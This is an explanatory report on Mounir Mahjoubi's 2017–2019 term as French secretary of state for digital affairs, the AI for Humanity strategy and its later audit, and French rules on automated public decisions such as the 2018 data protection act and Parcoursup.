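# Mounir Mahjoubi as French secretary of state for digital affairs, 2017–2019, and the AI for Humanity strategy

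## The post of secretary of state for digital affairs and how it changed

Mounir Mahjoubi was France's secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior minister in Édouard Philippe's government, from 17 May 2017 to 27 March 2019. During that time President Emmanuel Macron announced a national strategy for artificial intelligence, AI for Humanity, and the government began to carry it out. Mahjoubi came more from technology than from politics. He had spent nine years as a network and security technician, he told deputies at a hearing on 25 October 2017 (*Audition de M. Mounir Mahjoubi, secrétaire d'État chargé du numérique*, Assemblée nationale, 2017). He then co-founded La Ruche qui dit Oui!, an online platform through which farmers sell directly to consumers. In 2016 he became chair of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), an advisory council on digital policy, and left in early 2017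 to run the digital side of Macron's presidential campaign. A month after his appointment as secretary of state, he also won a parliamentary seat in the nineteenth arrondissement of Paris, but he could not sit in parliament while he was a member of the government.

### What a secretary of state can do

Secretary of state is the lowest rank of minister in France, and the holder does not legally count as a minister when countersigning decrees. In *Question écrite n° 45718*, the deputy Michel Zumkeller (2013) asked which laws still lacked the decrees needed to apply them. The government's reply, in June 2015, relied on article 22 of the Constitution, under which the ministers who must carry out a Prime Minister's decree countersign it. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had ruled in 2011 that a secretary of state is not a minister for that purpose. A secretary of state acts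 on powers delegated by a full minister, signs decrees only alongside that minister, and is not directly responsible for drafting the decrees that put a new law into effect.

That reply concerned, among others, Axelle Lemaire, who held the digital portfolio before Mahjoubi and received her delegated powers by a decree of April 2014. As was usual, the economy minister, Michel Sapin, and the secretary of state then in charge of digital affairs both signed a decree of 4 May 2017, published in the official gazette, the Journal officiel (2017).

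A secretary of state can do a lot without signing authority. Mahjoubi spoke for France at a meeting of the G7's digital ministers in Turin in September 2017 and at the European Union's telecommunications council in Luxembourg a month later, and he answered to parliament for all digital affairs. But his power to make decisions depended on whose delegate he was and which services he could instruct, and both changed during his time in office.

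### From the Prime Minister's office to Bercy

On 17 May 2017 Mahjoubi became secretary of state to the Prime Minister. Previous holders of the post had worked under the economy minister, and in February 2017 the deputy Francis Hillmeyer still addressed the digital secretary of state by the older title, under that minister, in *Question écrite n° 102633*. Syntec Numérique (2017), the trade body for IT services companies and software publishers, had asked during the campaign for digital affairs to be placed under the Prime Minister, and on the day of the appointment it welcomed a "strong signal".

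The post came with few resources at first. In September, at another hearing, *Audition de M. Mounir Mahjoubi, secrétaire d'État chargé du numérique* (Assemblée nationale, 2017), Mahjoubi told the culture and education committee that his team had five people. He counted the Agence du numérique, which supported digital projects in the regions, among his services, but others also had a claim on it. The decree that created the agency (Journal officiel, 2015) placed it under the head of the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The minister for territorial cohesion had an interest too, and *Décret no 2017-1075 du 24 mai 2017* (Journal officiel, 2017), which defines that minister's powers, refers to the agency's founding decree.

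Mahjoubi told deputies on 25 October 2017 that he "directed" DINSIC, the directorate in charge of the state's shared computer systems. At the same hearing, the deputy Christine Hennion pointed out that DINSIC belonged to the secretariat for modernising public action (SGMAP) and asked what his personal role would be. He replied that the government would announce the new structure once it had consulted the unions.

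Decree 2017-1584 of 20 November 2017 split the modernisation secretariat into two directorates (main articles in DITP, *Une nouvelle organisation pour la transformation publique et numérique de l'Etat*, 2017). The DITP, responsible for the reform of public services, went to Gérald Darmanin, the minister for state reform and public accounts. DINSIC went to the digital minister, "by delegation from the Prime Minister". The separation was incomplete. DINSIC was attached to the secretary general of the government, Darmanin could also call on it, and the head of the DITP had to keep digital projects in line with the government's decisions on public reform. The reorganisation required changes to nine earlier decrees, which are listed in the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Décret n° 2017-1584 relatif à la direction interministérielle de la transformation publique* (2017).

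Still, it gave Mahjoubi authority over DINSIC, a directorate with real powers. Its head, Henri Verdier, told the finance committee in February 2018 that the state was "disarmed" in computing (Assemblée nationale, *Auditions sur la transformation publique et la modernisation numérique de l'État*, 2018). Some tax operations, he said, ran on a programming language that schools no longer taught, so officials had to call people back from retirement. He said DINSIC ran the network that linked 14,000 government buildings, and FranceConnect, a single login that 3 million people already used for 300 public sites. It also had something close to a veto over large IT projects, since no ministry could start one costing more than €9 million without its approval. Verdier put such projects at about thirty a year, but DINSIC's activity report (2018) counts only seven approvals between mid-2017 and mid-2018,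 for projects worth a total of €302 million.

The same report says that three times a year DINSIC reviewed the state's sixty or so largest IT projects, together worth €2.5 billion, and warned the secretary of state's office of those that might run over. In the summer of 2018 it proposed that the government stop one of them, the personnel system SIRHEN. The directorate's ceiling on permanent posts rose from 117.1 to 144.4 at the end of 2017, but 19 of the 27.3 new posts were for support and communications work that the old secretariat used to do. One of the remaining posts went to a coordinator of the national AI strategy.

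CNNum, the council that Mahjoubi had chaired, also worked alongside the digital minister. A job notice from the Conseil national du numérique (2018) describes its task as studying digital questions across society, the economy and public action. In December 2017, the government asked the council's new chair, the investor Marie Ekeland, to revise its newly published list of members. She resigned, and most of the members left with her. Under her successor, Salwa Toko, the council met in plenary on 4 July 2018. Its first task was the national consultation on digital regulation that Mahjoubi had announced.

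The third arrangement dates from the reshuffle of 16 October 2018, the date given for the relevant decree in the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2018-913 du 24 octobre 2018* (2018). Mahjoubi kept the digital portfolio but was no longer attached to the Prime Minister. The Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances' *Agenda de Mounir Mahjoubi* (2018), which covers a week in December, gives his official title as secretary of state to the minister of the economy and finance and to the minister of public action and accounts. He therefore served under both Bruno Le Maire and Darmanin, although some accounts mention only Le Maire. Both ministers had their offices at Bercy, the site in eastern Paris that gives the finance ministries their nickname. The diary lists a meeting there between Mahjoubi and online retailers about how platforms treat small businesses.

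The move also cast doubt on his authority over DINSIC. A secretary of state who answered to Darmanin could hardly command, in the Prime Minister's name, a directorate that Darmanin himself could only call on. The Journal officiel's *Décret no 2019-1088 du 25 octobre 2019* (2019), which set out the role of DINSIC's successor, DINUM, reversed the November 2017 arrangement. It gave the public accounts minister authority over the directorate and allowed the digital secretary of state to call on it.

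Mahjoubi left the government on 27 March 2019 to seek the mayoralty of Paris. So did the government's spokesman, Benjamin Griveaux, whom their party chose as its candidate that July. Cédric O, who had advised both Macron and Philippe on digital matters, took over on 31 March. The post remained as the reshuffle had left it, and O had the same two superiors when deputies heard him on 10 July 2019 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Cédric O*, 2019). Decree no. 2019-295 of 10 April gave him his delegated powers.

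### The priorities of October 2017

Mahjoubi explained his aims for the post most clearly at a hearing on 25 October 2017, when he still served under the Prime Minister. He told the economic affairs committee that he had four priorities.

Mahjoubi's first priority was the economy, and within it small firms rather than start-ups. France had about 3 million small and very small businesses, which by his figures provided half of all jobs and 80 per cent of those outside the large cities. He wanted them to take a "first digital step", such as putting a catalogue online, and said that this alone could raise a firm's sales by 20 to 40 per cent. In September he hoped to reach 100,000 firms within a year, but four weeks later he spoke of one or two million within a year or two. For start-ups he promoted French Tech Diversité, a programme that had chosen 35 young companies whose founders came from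 poorer districts. It paid the founders a wage for the first nine to twelve months, because investors' money did not customarily cover one and these founders had no family savings to live on.

His second priority was the state's own digital transformation. Each ministry had built its own systems without common rules, and he had asked DINSIC to design a shared platform with one digital identity for each citizen, a common language for exchanging data between offices, and built-in protection of that data. All administrative procedures were to be available online by 2022. He gave the example of the allowance for disabled adults, for which nearly every département still used paper forms. Two were trying an online form with a DINSIC team, and it had cut the wait by two to three weeks.

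Inclusion followed from this, since a fully digital administration would shut out the 13 million people who could not use it. Mahjoubi wanted better network coverage, help for those who could learn, and in-person service at a counter for those who never would. The last of the four was security and sovereignty, where he again focused on small firms. He said an attack that brought down fifty of them was a misfortune, but one that brought down 50,000 was a danger to the country. The government had just opened cybermalveillance.gouv.fr, a site that directs victims of an attack to certified technicians.

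Artificial intelligence was not one of the four priorities. The committee's chair, Roland Lescure, brought it up in his welcome, as the subject of a mission that the government had given to a deputy. Mahjoubi mentioned it only late in the hearing, in an answer about Europe, when he listed it among the questions that the European Commission had yet to take up. In September, however, he had presented the same four priorities to the culture committee and included AI in two of them, once as a tool for schools, courts and policing and once as an ethical problem. Both times he referred to the report that Cédric Villani was preparing. At this stage AI was a topic within his programme, and Villani was studying it for the government.

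### The Prime Minister or a large ministry

Three of these four priorities involved several ministries, which was Mahjoubi's own argument for being attached to the Prime Minister. His predecessors had been responsible for the digital economy, but he told the culture committee that he was in charge of digital affairs as a whole, because the technology was changing how people worked, traded and practised democracy. He called himself an "accelerator" and said he would be proud to be the last holder of the post, since that would mean every minister had taken on the job. Virginie Duby-Muller, a deputy, also welcomed the attachment to the Prime Minister because digital policy involved several ministries. Her colleague Laure de La Raudière called for much firmer steering from Matignon, the Prime Minister's office. A year after parliament had passed the law for a Digital Republic, which among other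 things opens up public data, half of its implementing decrees had still not appeared.

Mahjoubi's reply to her tends to support the other side. He said the unpublished decrees were already in his file when he arrived, and the few published since had been signed by the Prime Minister and the finance minister. Much of his programme depended on Bercy in this way. The enterprise directorate there was drawing up the plan for small firms, which he announced with Le Maire and Griveaux, who was then at the economy ministry. Le Maire proposed the tax on large platforms. Darmanin chaired the committee that chose projects for the €700 million the government had set aside to transform public services, as the head of the DITP told the finance committee in February 2018. Mahjoubi and Delphine Gény-Stephann, a secretary of state at the economy ministry, co-chaired the council that brought digital companies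 and manufacturers together, according to the Gouvernement français' 2018 press kit *Transformer notre industrie par le numérique*. His team of five, working for a busy Prime Minister, had to rely on persuading these people because it could not do their work itself.

In 2024 the digital portfolio went to the ministry of higher education and research. In *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, the deputy Philippe Latombe asked the new secretary of state what the portfolio now covered. He noted that the post ranked last in the government's order of precedence, and compared this with its earlier attachment to the economy and finance ministry (Bercy).

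DINSIC's veto over large IT projects is weaker evidence for placing the post under the Prime Minister than it seems. The power dates from a decree of August 2014, when the digital secretary of state was at the economy ministry, and the decree of October 2019 kept it after the post had returned there. The veto requires a directorate that acts in the Prime Minister's name, but it does not much matter which ministry the secretary of state belongs to. For the economy and the state's own computers, the double attachment of October 2018 was therefore a reasonable trade, since it put Mahjoubi in the same building as the people who controlled the money and the staff. Inclusion and security probably suffered, because neither Le Maire nor Darmanin was in charge of the social agencies that met people in difficulty, which answered to the health minister, Agnès Buzyn, or of the national cybersecurity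 agency, which came under the Prime Minister's services. Governments have continued to adjust the balance. According to DINUM's *Note d'organisation de la direction interministérielle du numérique* (2025), the directorate now answers jointly to the Prime Minister and the minister for public action.

The words "artificial intelligence" were added to the title in September 2024, when Clara Chappaz became secretary of state. Latombe put his question to her that October. Anne Le Hénanff took over the portfolio in October 2025, with the higher rank of minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs.

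## From the Villani report to the AI for Humanity strategy

France already had an AI plan from the previous government when Mahjoubi took office. Axelle Lemaire had started it, under the name France IA, while she held the digital portfolio. Seventeen working groups drew up about sixty proposals between January and March 2017, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle une stratégie nationale pour janvier la santé au menu*. The groups presented their report in front of President François Hollande on 21 March, the first event listed in the Observatoire de l'IA (Panthéon-Sorbonne)'s *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2022). Hollande had less than two months left in office, and his successor's government commissioned a new report, whose team used France IA as one of its sources.

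Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave that commission on 8 September 2017 to Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and deputy of the governing party. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Philippe had entrusted the strategy to Villani and Mahjoubi together. However, the report's title page lists the commission as Villani's alone, and Mahjoubi spoke of it that autumn as Villani's work, so Mahjoubi was probably less closely involved than the newspaper suggested. In the report's foreword, Villani thanks the secretary of state for his "full support" with the initial guidelines and specialist colleagues for their expertise (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2018).

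Four of the mission's six listed members came from CNNum's staff, including its secretary general, Yann Bonnet. The other two were Marc Schoenauer, a research director at Inria, the national computer science institute, and Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer from the defence procurement agency. Mahjoubi had chaired CNNum until early 2017 and may well have known some of these people, but that does not mean he contributed to their report. The mission heard from about 450 people, consulted another 1,600 online and travelled as far as Palo Alto and Beijing. Villani gave parliament an interim report on 7 December (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 8*, 2017), and the mission ended on 8 March 2018.

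### Villani's advice

Villani did not think France could catch up by copying the leaders. *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), the mission's short summary, put the United States and China in front, followed by Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom. It argued that Europe had to invent its own model and did not necessarily need a "European Google" to join them.

Villani put data first because most AI systems learn from it. He wanted the state to encourage companies to pool their data, to open up some privately held data case by case, and to concentrate on four sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. For research, he proposed a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, called 3IA, where academics, students and companies would work together. Public researchers would get a supercomputer, more freedom to work in industry, and better careers, especially in their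 first years. Other chapters of the report dealt with employment, ethics and a shared AI team inside the state.

The technology writer Olivier Ezratty pointed out that the interim document of December 2017 had made an "innovative and ambitious" industrial and economic policy its first line of thought, but he found very little of that policy in the final text. He acknowledged that the government's strategy could still change, as Macron had said when presenting it.

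### Macron's decisions of 29 March 2018

The public heard about both the report and the strategy on 29 March 2018, at the Collège de France in Paris, so the two are easy to confuse. The report was advice to the Prime Minister, and parliament's minutes of 5 April still describe it that way (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). The strategy was the set of decisions Macron announced in his closing speech.

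*Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) recounts that Mahjoubi opened the day with Villani and later debated data and the citizen with Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University. Frédérique Vidal, the minister for higher education and research, discussed the appeal of public research with Yann LeCun of Facebook. Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, discussed how to produce AI champions with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Research and industry thus went to the full ministers who controlled those budgets.

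Macron set out four aims: to strengthen the network of AI talent and research, to open up data, to fund projects in sectors from health to transport, and to lead a political and ethical debate. He promised more than €1.5 billion of public money by the end of his term in 2022, including nearly €400 million for calls for projects and "grands défis", large innovation challenges. Inria would coordinate a national research programme around four or five institutes, and individually funded research chairs would attract leading scientists. Public researchers would be able to spend half their time on a private project, up from 20 per cent. Macron also proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

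That day, Samsung, Fujitsu, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced plans for AI research offices in France, The Connexion reported. Bertrand Pailhès, who later coordinated the strategy, told parliament in September 2019 why the government had welcomed them (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès*, 2019). These firms had already hired away many French researchers, and the government preferred to have those researchers work in Paris, where they might later found a company or return to public research, than in California or London.

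### Proposals kept, changed and dropped

The government adopted Villani's proposal for institutes almost unchanged. He had asked for a nationally coordinated network, starting with a call for projects. Macron accepted both the network and the call, and the call produced four institutes.

Villani wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI, but Macron promised to double it. The Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes) found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state then spent none of the €128 million it had set aside for university courses below the doctorate.

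The government adopted only the voluntary part of Villani's advice on private data. In September 2018 it invited companies and public bodies to propose ways of sharing data, and more than 70 had replied two months later. None of the data measures it listed that November required companies to open their data. To improve research careers, the government mainly offered a limited number of well-funded chairs, which did little for the ordinary young researchers Villani had in mind. The Court later heard that unattractive salaries still put off recruits from abroad.

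About a third of Villani's recommendations remained largely undone in 2025, by the Court's count.

### Where the €1.5 billion came from

Little of the €1.5 billion was new money. The Court found that the government had mostly redirected existing ministry budgets and drawn on funds it already had, such as the investment programmes for the future and the €10 billion fund for innovation and industry. This allowed quick announcements without new schemes. It also made the spending so hard to follow that officials had great difficulty reconstructing it for the auditors. With that warning, the Court gives these figures for 2018 to 2022:

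| Field | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Higher education below the doctorate | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Pailhès had told parliament that the €1.5 billion was the "additional effort" due to the strategy. This is defensible only in the sense that some of the money might have gone to other subjects without the strategy, but most of it did not increase total state spending. Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* mentions €500 million in private money on top of the public funds, but the Court could not establish any reliable figure for private funding.

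The shortfall was largest in the economic part of the strategy, where the state committed less than a third of what it had planned. Le Maire and Cédric O did not present that part until July 2019, more than three months after Mahjoubi left the government.

### Mahjoubi's part after the speech

Villani had recommended a coordinator to keep the ministries' work progressing, and Mahjoubi appointed Bertrand Pailhès, according to Télécom Paris' *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès* (2018). Pailhès, an engineer, had been Lemaire's chief of staff and had worked on her law for a Digital Republic. He joined DINSIC, the directorate then under Mahjoubi's authority.

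The date of Pailhès's appointment is uncertain. Télécom Paris, where he had studied, reported it on 25 September 2018, while his profile at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists him in the post from July. According to the Court, the first coordinator was in place from February 2018, before Villani had delivered the report that recommended one. July seems most likely, since Pailhès said in September 2019 that he had arrived a little over a year earlier.

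Pailhès had very little power to give orders. He kept a spreadsheet of some sixty actions, chaired a committee of nine ministries and several agencies, and handled subjects that no ministry was responsible for, such as ethics. Teams of five to ten people in the main ministries did the work. He told parliament that one of his first aims had been to make sure officials would carry out the plan even if political priorities, ministers or their advisers changed. The plan survived Mahjoubi's departure. In March 2020 the Prime Minister chose Renaud Vedel as the next coordinator and moved the post to the economy ministry (Premier ministre, *Nomination de M. Renaud Vedel comme Coordinateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2020).

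The clearest record of Mahjoubi's involvement is the editorial he and Vidal signed for the *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA*, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's research plan of 28 November 2018. The plan set a budget of €1,023 million up to 2022. The French state would pay €665 million, and partners such as companies and the European Union would pay the rest. The state's share exceeds the Court's figure for research partly because it includes €100 million for the grands défis, which the Court counts under the economy.

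Most of the plan gave figures for Macron's promises. The 3IA network would cost €300 million in total. Forty chairs would support researchers outside the institutes, and the number of doctoral students funded each year would rise from 250 to 500. The national research agency would receive €100 million for AI projects. A new supercomputer near Paris would have more than a thousand graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. Facebook gave $3 million towards computing power.

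Vidal's ministry published the plan and Inria was to run it, so Mahjoubi's signature shows political backing more than management. He was more directly involved in AI for the state's own services, since DINSIC ran that part of the strategy. A call for projects in June 2018 drew 52 applications from public bodies, and six won support that November. In DINSIC's leaflet on the winners, Mahjoubi said that AI helped officials in their daily work and let them concentrate on the core of their jobs.

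The editorial also touches on Europe's place between the United States and China, though it names neither country. Mahjoubi and Vidal wrote that "several models of digital society" were possible and that France wanted progress that served people and the planet. Pailhès was blunter in 2019, when he contrasted "very political" influences from Asia with "very commercial" ones from North America and said that Europe had to assert its own model.

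People other than Mahjoubi made several of the main decisions. Both Cassard and the research plan attribute the €1.5 billion and the strategy's priorities to Macron. An innovation council launched the first two grands défis in July 2018, one on medical diagnosis and the other on certifying AI systems. The armed forces ministry managed its own share of the money. An international jury made the final choice of 3IA institutes in April 2019, after Mahjoubi had resigned.

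### Was it enough?

Macron had described AI as a "winner takes all" race with the United States and China in an interview with Wired, summarised in Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018). If he was right, €1.5 billion over five years was a small investment. Pailhès himself quoted a press estimate that the Chinese government was investing $13.5 billion over three years, more than ten times as much per year. He also conceded that a French chair brought a researcher between €250,000 and €1 million, while the field's biggest names could expect €5 million to €20 million in the United States or Canada. Claude de Ganay, a deputy who had co-written parliament's 2017 report on AI, complained at the same hearing of a large gap in funding and said that Chinese and American companies were taking France's young talent.

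Pailhès replied for the government that a fair comparison would also count the laboratories and salaries France was already paying for, and that few European countries had a research base of that size. He also pointed to a proposed EU programme for digital technology that included €2.5 billion for AI. The first argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but he did not say whether the Chinese figure also left out universities. The EU money depended on budgets that were still under negotiation.

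Computing power is a fairer test than total spending because the machines can be compared directly. Jean Zay, the supercomputer in the research plan, began operating in 2019 with 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion operations a second. Summit in the United States had 200, and the Swiss machine Piz Daint had 25. France enlarged Jean Zay to 37 petaflops by June 2022, but after each extension researchers asked for more time than it could offer. The Court still counts it among the successes of the first phase because it gave many teams cheap or free access to a kind of machine they had lacked.

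### The institutes and the second phase

The four 3IA institutes are in Paris, Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse. By the Court's count they have 150 chairs, only 8 per cent of them international. Inria estimates that in four years the institutes brought together more than 500 researchers, paid for nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. But the institutes did not sign their agreements with the state until the summer of 2020 and were not fully under way until 2021, three years after Macron's speech, when some of their research plans risked being out of date. The jury had also given more weight to the projects than to the institutions behind them, and so passed over Paris-Saclay, one of the country's strongest universities.

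The open data policy did worse. The Health Data Hub, a platform meant to give researchers a single point of access to the nation's health records, cost about €80 million. It stored its data with an American cloud company, which led to a long dispute over privacy and sovereignty. In January 2022 the government stopped seeking the data protection authority's permission for the platform to hold a copy of the main health database. In July 2025 it announced a new contract to host that copy under French or European control, with a start planned for the summer of 2026.

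The government announced a second phase in November 2021 without first evaluating the earlier one as a whole. It promised €1.5 billion of state money, but later cut this to €1,055 million as public finances tightened. It also moved some of the money to generative AI, which it had not planned for before ChatGPT appeared. The earlier research money had helped produce Bloom, a language model that the Court considers comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from the same period, but nobody assembled the companies and funding to turn it into a product. The 3IA institutes became "IA Clusters", alongside others including Paris-Saclay, after the state cut the clusters' budget from €450 million to €360 million. By June 2025, the state had paid out only €289 million for the whole second phase.

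The Court's overall judgement, published in November 2025, is more favourable than these details suggest. The Court credits the strategy with keeping French research from falling behind, and reports that France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. I would not put much weight on one year's movement in a ranking, or on the counts of researchers.

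Philippe spoke of 5,300 AI specialists in 2017 and the Court counts more than 4,000 in 2025, so the two figures must be based on different definitions.

Apart from research, the Court counts the growth of French AI start-ups as a success, because their number has doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000. It sharply criticises the strategy for doing little to spread AI beyond specialists. Schools, universities and public services have adapted slowly, and the second phase set aside only €10 million, or 1 per cent of its budget, to help companies adopt AI. This help for companies was the part of the strategy closest to Mahjoubi's first priority of October 2017, the small firms that had yet to take their "first digital step". The government has since acknowledged the gap in its plan *Osez l'IA*, which it calls the latest part of the 2018 strategy. It says that many firms do not see what AI could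 do for them or know where to begin, and it promises them local advisers.

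## Rules for algorithms in France and abroad

Axelle Lemaire, who had started France's previous AI plan, also left Mahjoubi rules on the algorithms that public bodies use, in the law for a Digital Republic of 7 October 2016. An algorithm here is any fixed series of steps that turns information into a result. Even a paper marking grid can count, according to *Les algorithmes publics*, a guide by Etalab, the state's open data team.

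The rules apply when a public body uses an algorithm to decide the case of a particular person, company or association, even if the algorithm only helps an official. The body must state on the decision the algorithm's purpose and the right to ask how it works. Anyone who asks can learn how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to the case, and what operations it performed. Bodies with more than fifty staff must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online, and anyone can request the source code. Exceptions protect secrets in areas such as national defence and the detection of offences, so the tax office need not reveal how it selects people for fraud checks.

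Online platforms have a separate duty to tell consumers clearly and fairly how they rank and remove content, goods and services. Mahjoubi had to bring these provisions into force. At the Assemblée nationale hearing of 25 October 2017, he said that nobody had fully measured the law's effects on companies and administrations when parliament passed it. For each missing decree, he was reconvening the interested parties to map their disagreements. This process had produced three decrees on platforms a few weeks earlier. Some said they could not meet the decrees' deadline of 1 January 2018. Mahjoubi kept the deadline but promised that officials would be "constructive" towards firms that showed the first signs of good will. He also denied wanting to abandon the remaining decrees.

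### Automated decisions in the 2018 data protection act

The Digital Republic Act dealt with disclosure but didn't settle whether a computer should be allowed to decide alone. France's data protection law of 1978 prohibited public bodies from basing a decision about a person solely on automated processing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from 25 May 2018, contains a similar ban but lets member states make exceptions if they protect the people affected. The government wanted such an exception for the many routine decisions officials make under precise rules. Mahjoubi and the justice minister, Nicole Belloubet, presented the bill containing this exception to the Assemblée nationale on 6 February 2018.

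The resulting act, law 2018-493 of 20 June 2018, allows automated administrative decisions on several conditions. The public body must tell the person that an algorithm was used and explain its rules and main features on request. It cannot use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. It must keep control of the program and of any changes to it, so that it can explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it handled the person's case. If the person appeals to the administration, an official must reconsider the decision, because an algorithm alone cannot decide an appeal.

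Parliament added the words about a detailed explanation. The government's bill had required public bodies only to keep control of their algorithms. Paula Forteza, the deputy in charge of the bill, added the purpose of that control in *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018).

Mahjoubi defended the exception in an Assemblée nationale debate on 7 February (*Compte rendu intégral*, 2018). He argued that an algorithm could be fairer than a bad decision from a badly organised process. He also promised that "no algorithm that cannot be explained may be used." He said black boxes were banned and would remain so, and described them as programs that learn by themselves until their creator cannot say why they produced one result rather than another.

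Deputies on the left wanted to delete the article. Ugo Bernalicis cited Compas, an American program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and said it did no better than people with no legal expertise. François Ruffin said that if officials had found more benefit fraud in the suburbs, an algorithm might send most of its checks there and reinforce existing discrimination. Mahjoubi had said earlier that evening that algorithms do "what they are told to do". That is a reasonable description of a program that applies written rules, but it does not address Ruffin's point, because a trained model can copy a discriminatory pattern from old files without being told to.

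Laurent Furst, on the right, had no objection in principle but could not tell which decisions the article covered, and asked for precise examples. Mahjoubi talked about university admissions and people who struggle with computers, but did not provide a list of examples.

Marietta Karamanli wanted every person concerned to receive the details of the algorithm without asking. Mahjoubi said this was impossible for now because only a human being could prepare individual explanations. She answered that most people would never ask, since they did not know about algorithms or understood them poorly. Her amendment lost by 58 votes to 13, but later experience supports her. The Défenseur des droits, the public ombudsman, reported in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) that it still received few complaints about algorithms, because people could not directly see how a decision had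 been made and so contested the result instead.

### The Senate and the Constitutional Council

The Senate's objections were more precise. In *Amendement n° COM-60*, its rapporteur, Joissains (2018), named three dangers. A program might ignore a relevant circumstance that nobody had written into it. It might set its own criteria without anyone knowing them. And an administration might hide policy choices in the code, avoiding the procedures for making regulations. She therefore wanted to allow automated decisions only where a program strictly applied legal rules to facts already established by other means, which would have ruled out automating any decision that needed judgement.

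The Assembly rejected that restriction, and Forteza called the Senate's position conservative and hard to understand. The two chambers also disagreed about penalties. Joissains proposed voiding any decision that lacked the notice about the algorithm, even when an official had made the final choice. Mahjoubi thought this too severe and unnecessary. On 12 April he accepted the penalty only for wholly automated decisions, in the government's *Amendement n° 10* (2018), and deputies agreed. The penalty took effect on 1 July 2020.

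More than sixty senators then referred the act to the Constitutional Council, which upheld the exception on 12 June 2018 but limited it. Under wording that Forteza had added in committee, a public body had to be able to explain its decision in detail. The Council ruled that the body therefore could not rely solely on a self-learning algorithm that could revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

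The ruling is narrower than Mahjoubi's promise to deputies that no unexplainable algorithm could be used at all. It covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm. An official may still make a decision with help from a machine-learning system that the public body cannot explain, as Etalab makes clear in its guide.

### One refusal, two kinds of program

Suppose a grant is open to students whose parents earn less than €30,000 a year, plus €3,000 for each brother or sister. A student's parents earn €34,000 and her file shows one brother, so her limit is €33,000 and her application is automatically refused. The office must tell her in the letter that an algorithm made the decision. If she asks, it must also give her the income figure and its source, the two amounts that set her limit, and the comparison of the income with that limit. She may notice that the office has overlooked her sister,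 who would raise the limit to €36,000. She can appeal, and an official has to look at the case.

Suppose the office instead uses a model trained on ten years of past decisions. It gives the same student a score of 0.42, and the office refuses anyone below 0.5. If the model keeps adjusting its own rules as new files arrive, and nobody approves the changes, the office cannot let it decide alone. If the office stops the training and approves the finished model, the Council's ban on programs that revise themselves no longer applies, but the office still has to explain the refusal intelligibly. Thousands of numerical weights would technically be parameters, but the student could not learn from them that her sister had been left out. A small model with a few understandable factors might meet the test, while a large neural network probably would not.

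The office could avoid most of this by having an official look at the score and sign the letter. The student could still demand a notice and the information listed in the 2016 law, but the office would no longer have to give her the detailed explanation required by the 2018 act, and a missing notice would not void the refusal. Her protection then depends on whether the official examines her file or just confirms the score. The Défenseur des droits devoted a large part of its 2024 report to this problem.

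The rules have also been poorly applied where they are clear. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics* (December 2020), Forteza asked the health and solidarity minister why the family benefits office apparently still gave no notice about its algorithms, notably for the in-work benefit (prime d'activité). If its decisions were fully automated, as she suspected, the omission could have made them void. The question lapsed in June 2022, when parliament's term ended.

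Forteza had more success with private companies. *Amendement n° 127* (Forteza, 2018), which Belloubet supported, lets people ask for the rules behind certain automated decisions by businesses, such as a bank's refusal of credit, except for secrets protected by law.

The French rules now apply alongside the EU's AI Act of 2024. They depend on whether an algorithm, however simple, contributed to a decision about someone. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and is stricter about those used in areas such as education, essential public services and justice. Its obligations take effect in stages. Under the timetable the Défenseur des droits gave in 2024, all the obligations for these high-risk systems would apply by 2030.

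### Parcoursup

University admissions tested Mahjoubi's commitment to transparency more severely than the general law did. The previous system, Admission Post-Bac (APB), had left thousands of school leavers without a place. In August 2017 the data protection authority, the CNIL, issued a formal notice to the higher education ministry, which ran APB. Mahjoubi said that APB dated from before "the era of transparency" and that the ministry had published its code clumsily because there were no rules on how to do it. APB's replacement, Parcoursup, came from a law of 8 March 2018 that Frédérique Vidal, the higher education minister, had put through parliament.

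In Parcoursup, a committee for each course, made up mostly of teachers, ranks the applicants, and a national program uses the rankings to send out offers. The committee can use a decision aid to sort the files, and it chooses how much weight to give marks and other criteria. The government promised to publish the code of both the national program and the decision aid. But the March law largely exempted the committees from the usual duties to disclose their algorithms, so they could keep their settings secret.

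The Senate removed this exemption from the law, and on 12 April Mahjoubi asked deputies to restore it, in a speech recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2018). He said that teachers would examine every file and that their choice of settings was part of their deliberations, which the courts treated as secret. Without that protection, he argued, committees afraid of lawsuits would either give up the tool or apply it mechanically, bringing back the purely algorithmic selection that people had disliked in APB. Applicants could still ask for the criteria and the reasons for a decision, and an ethics committee would report to parliament each year.

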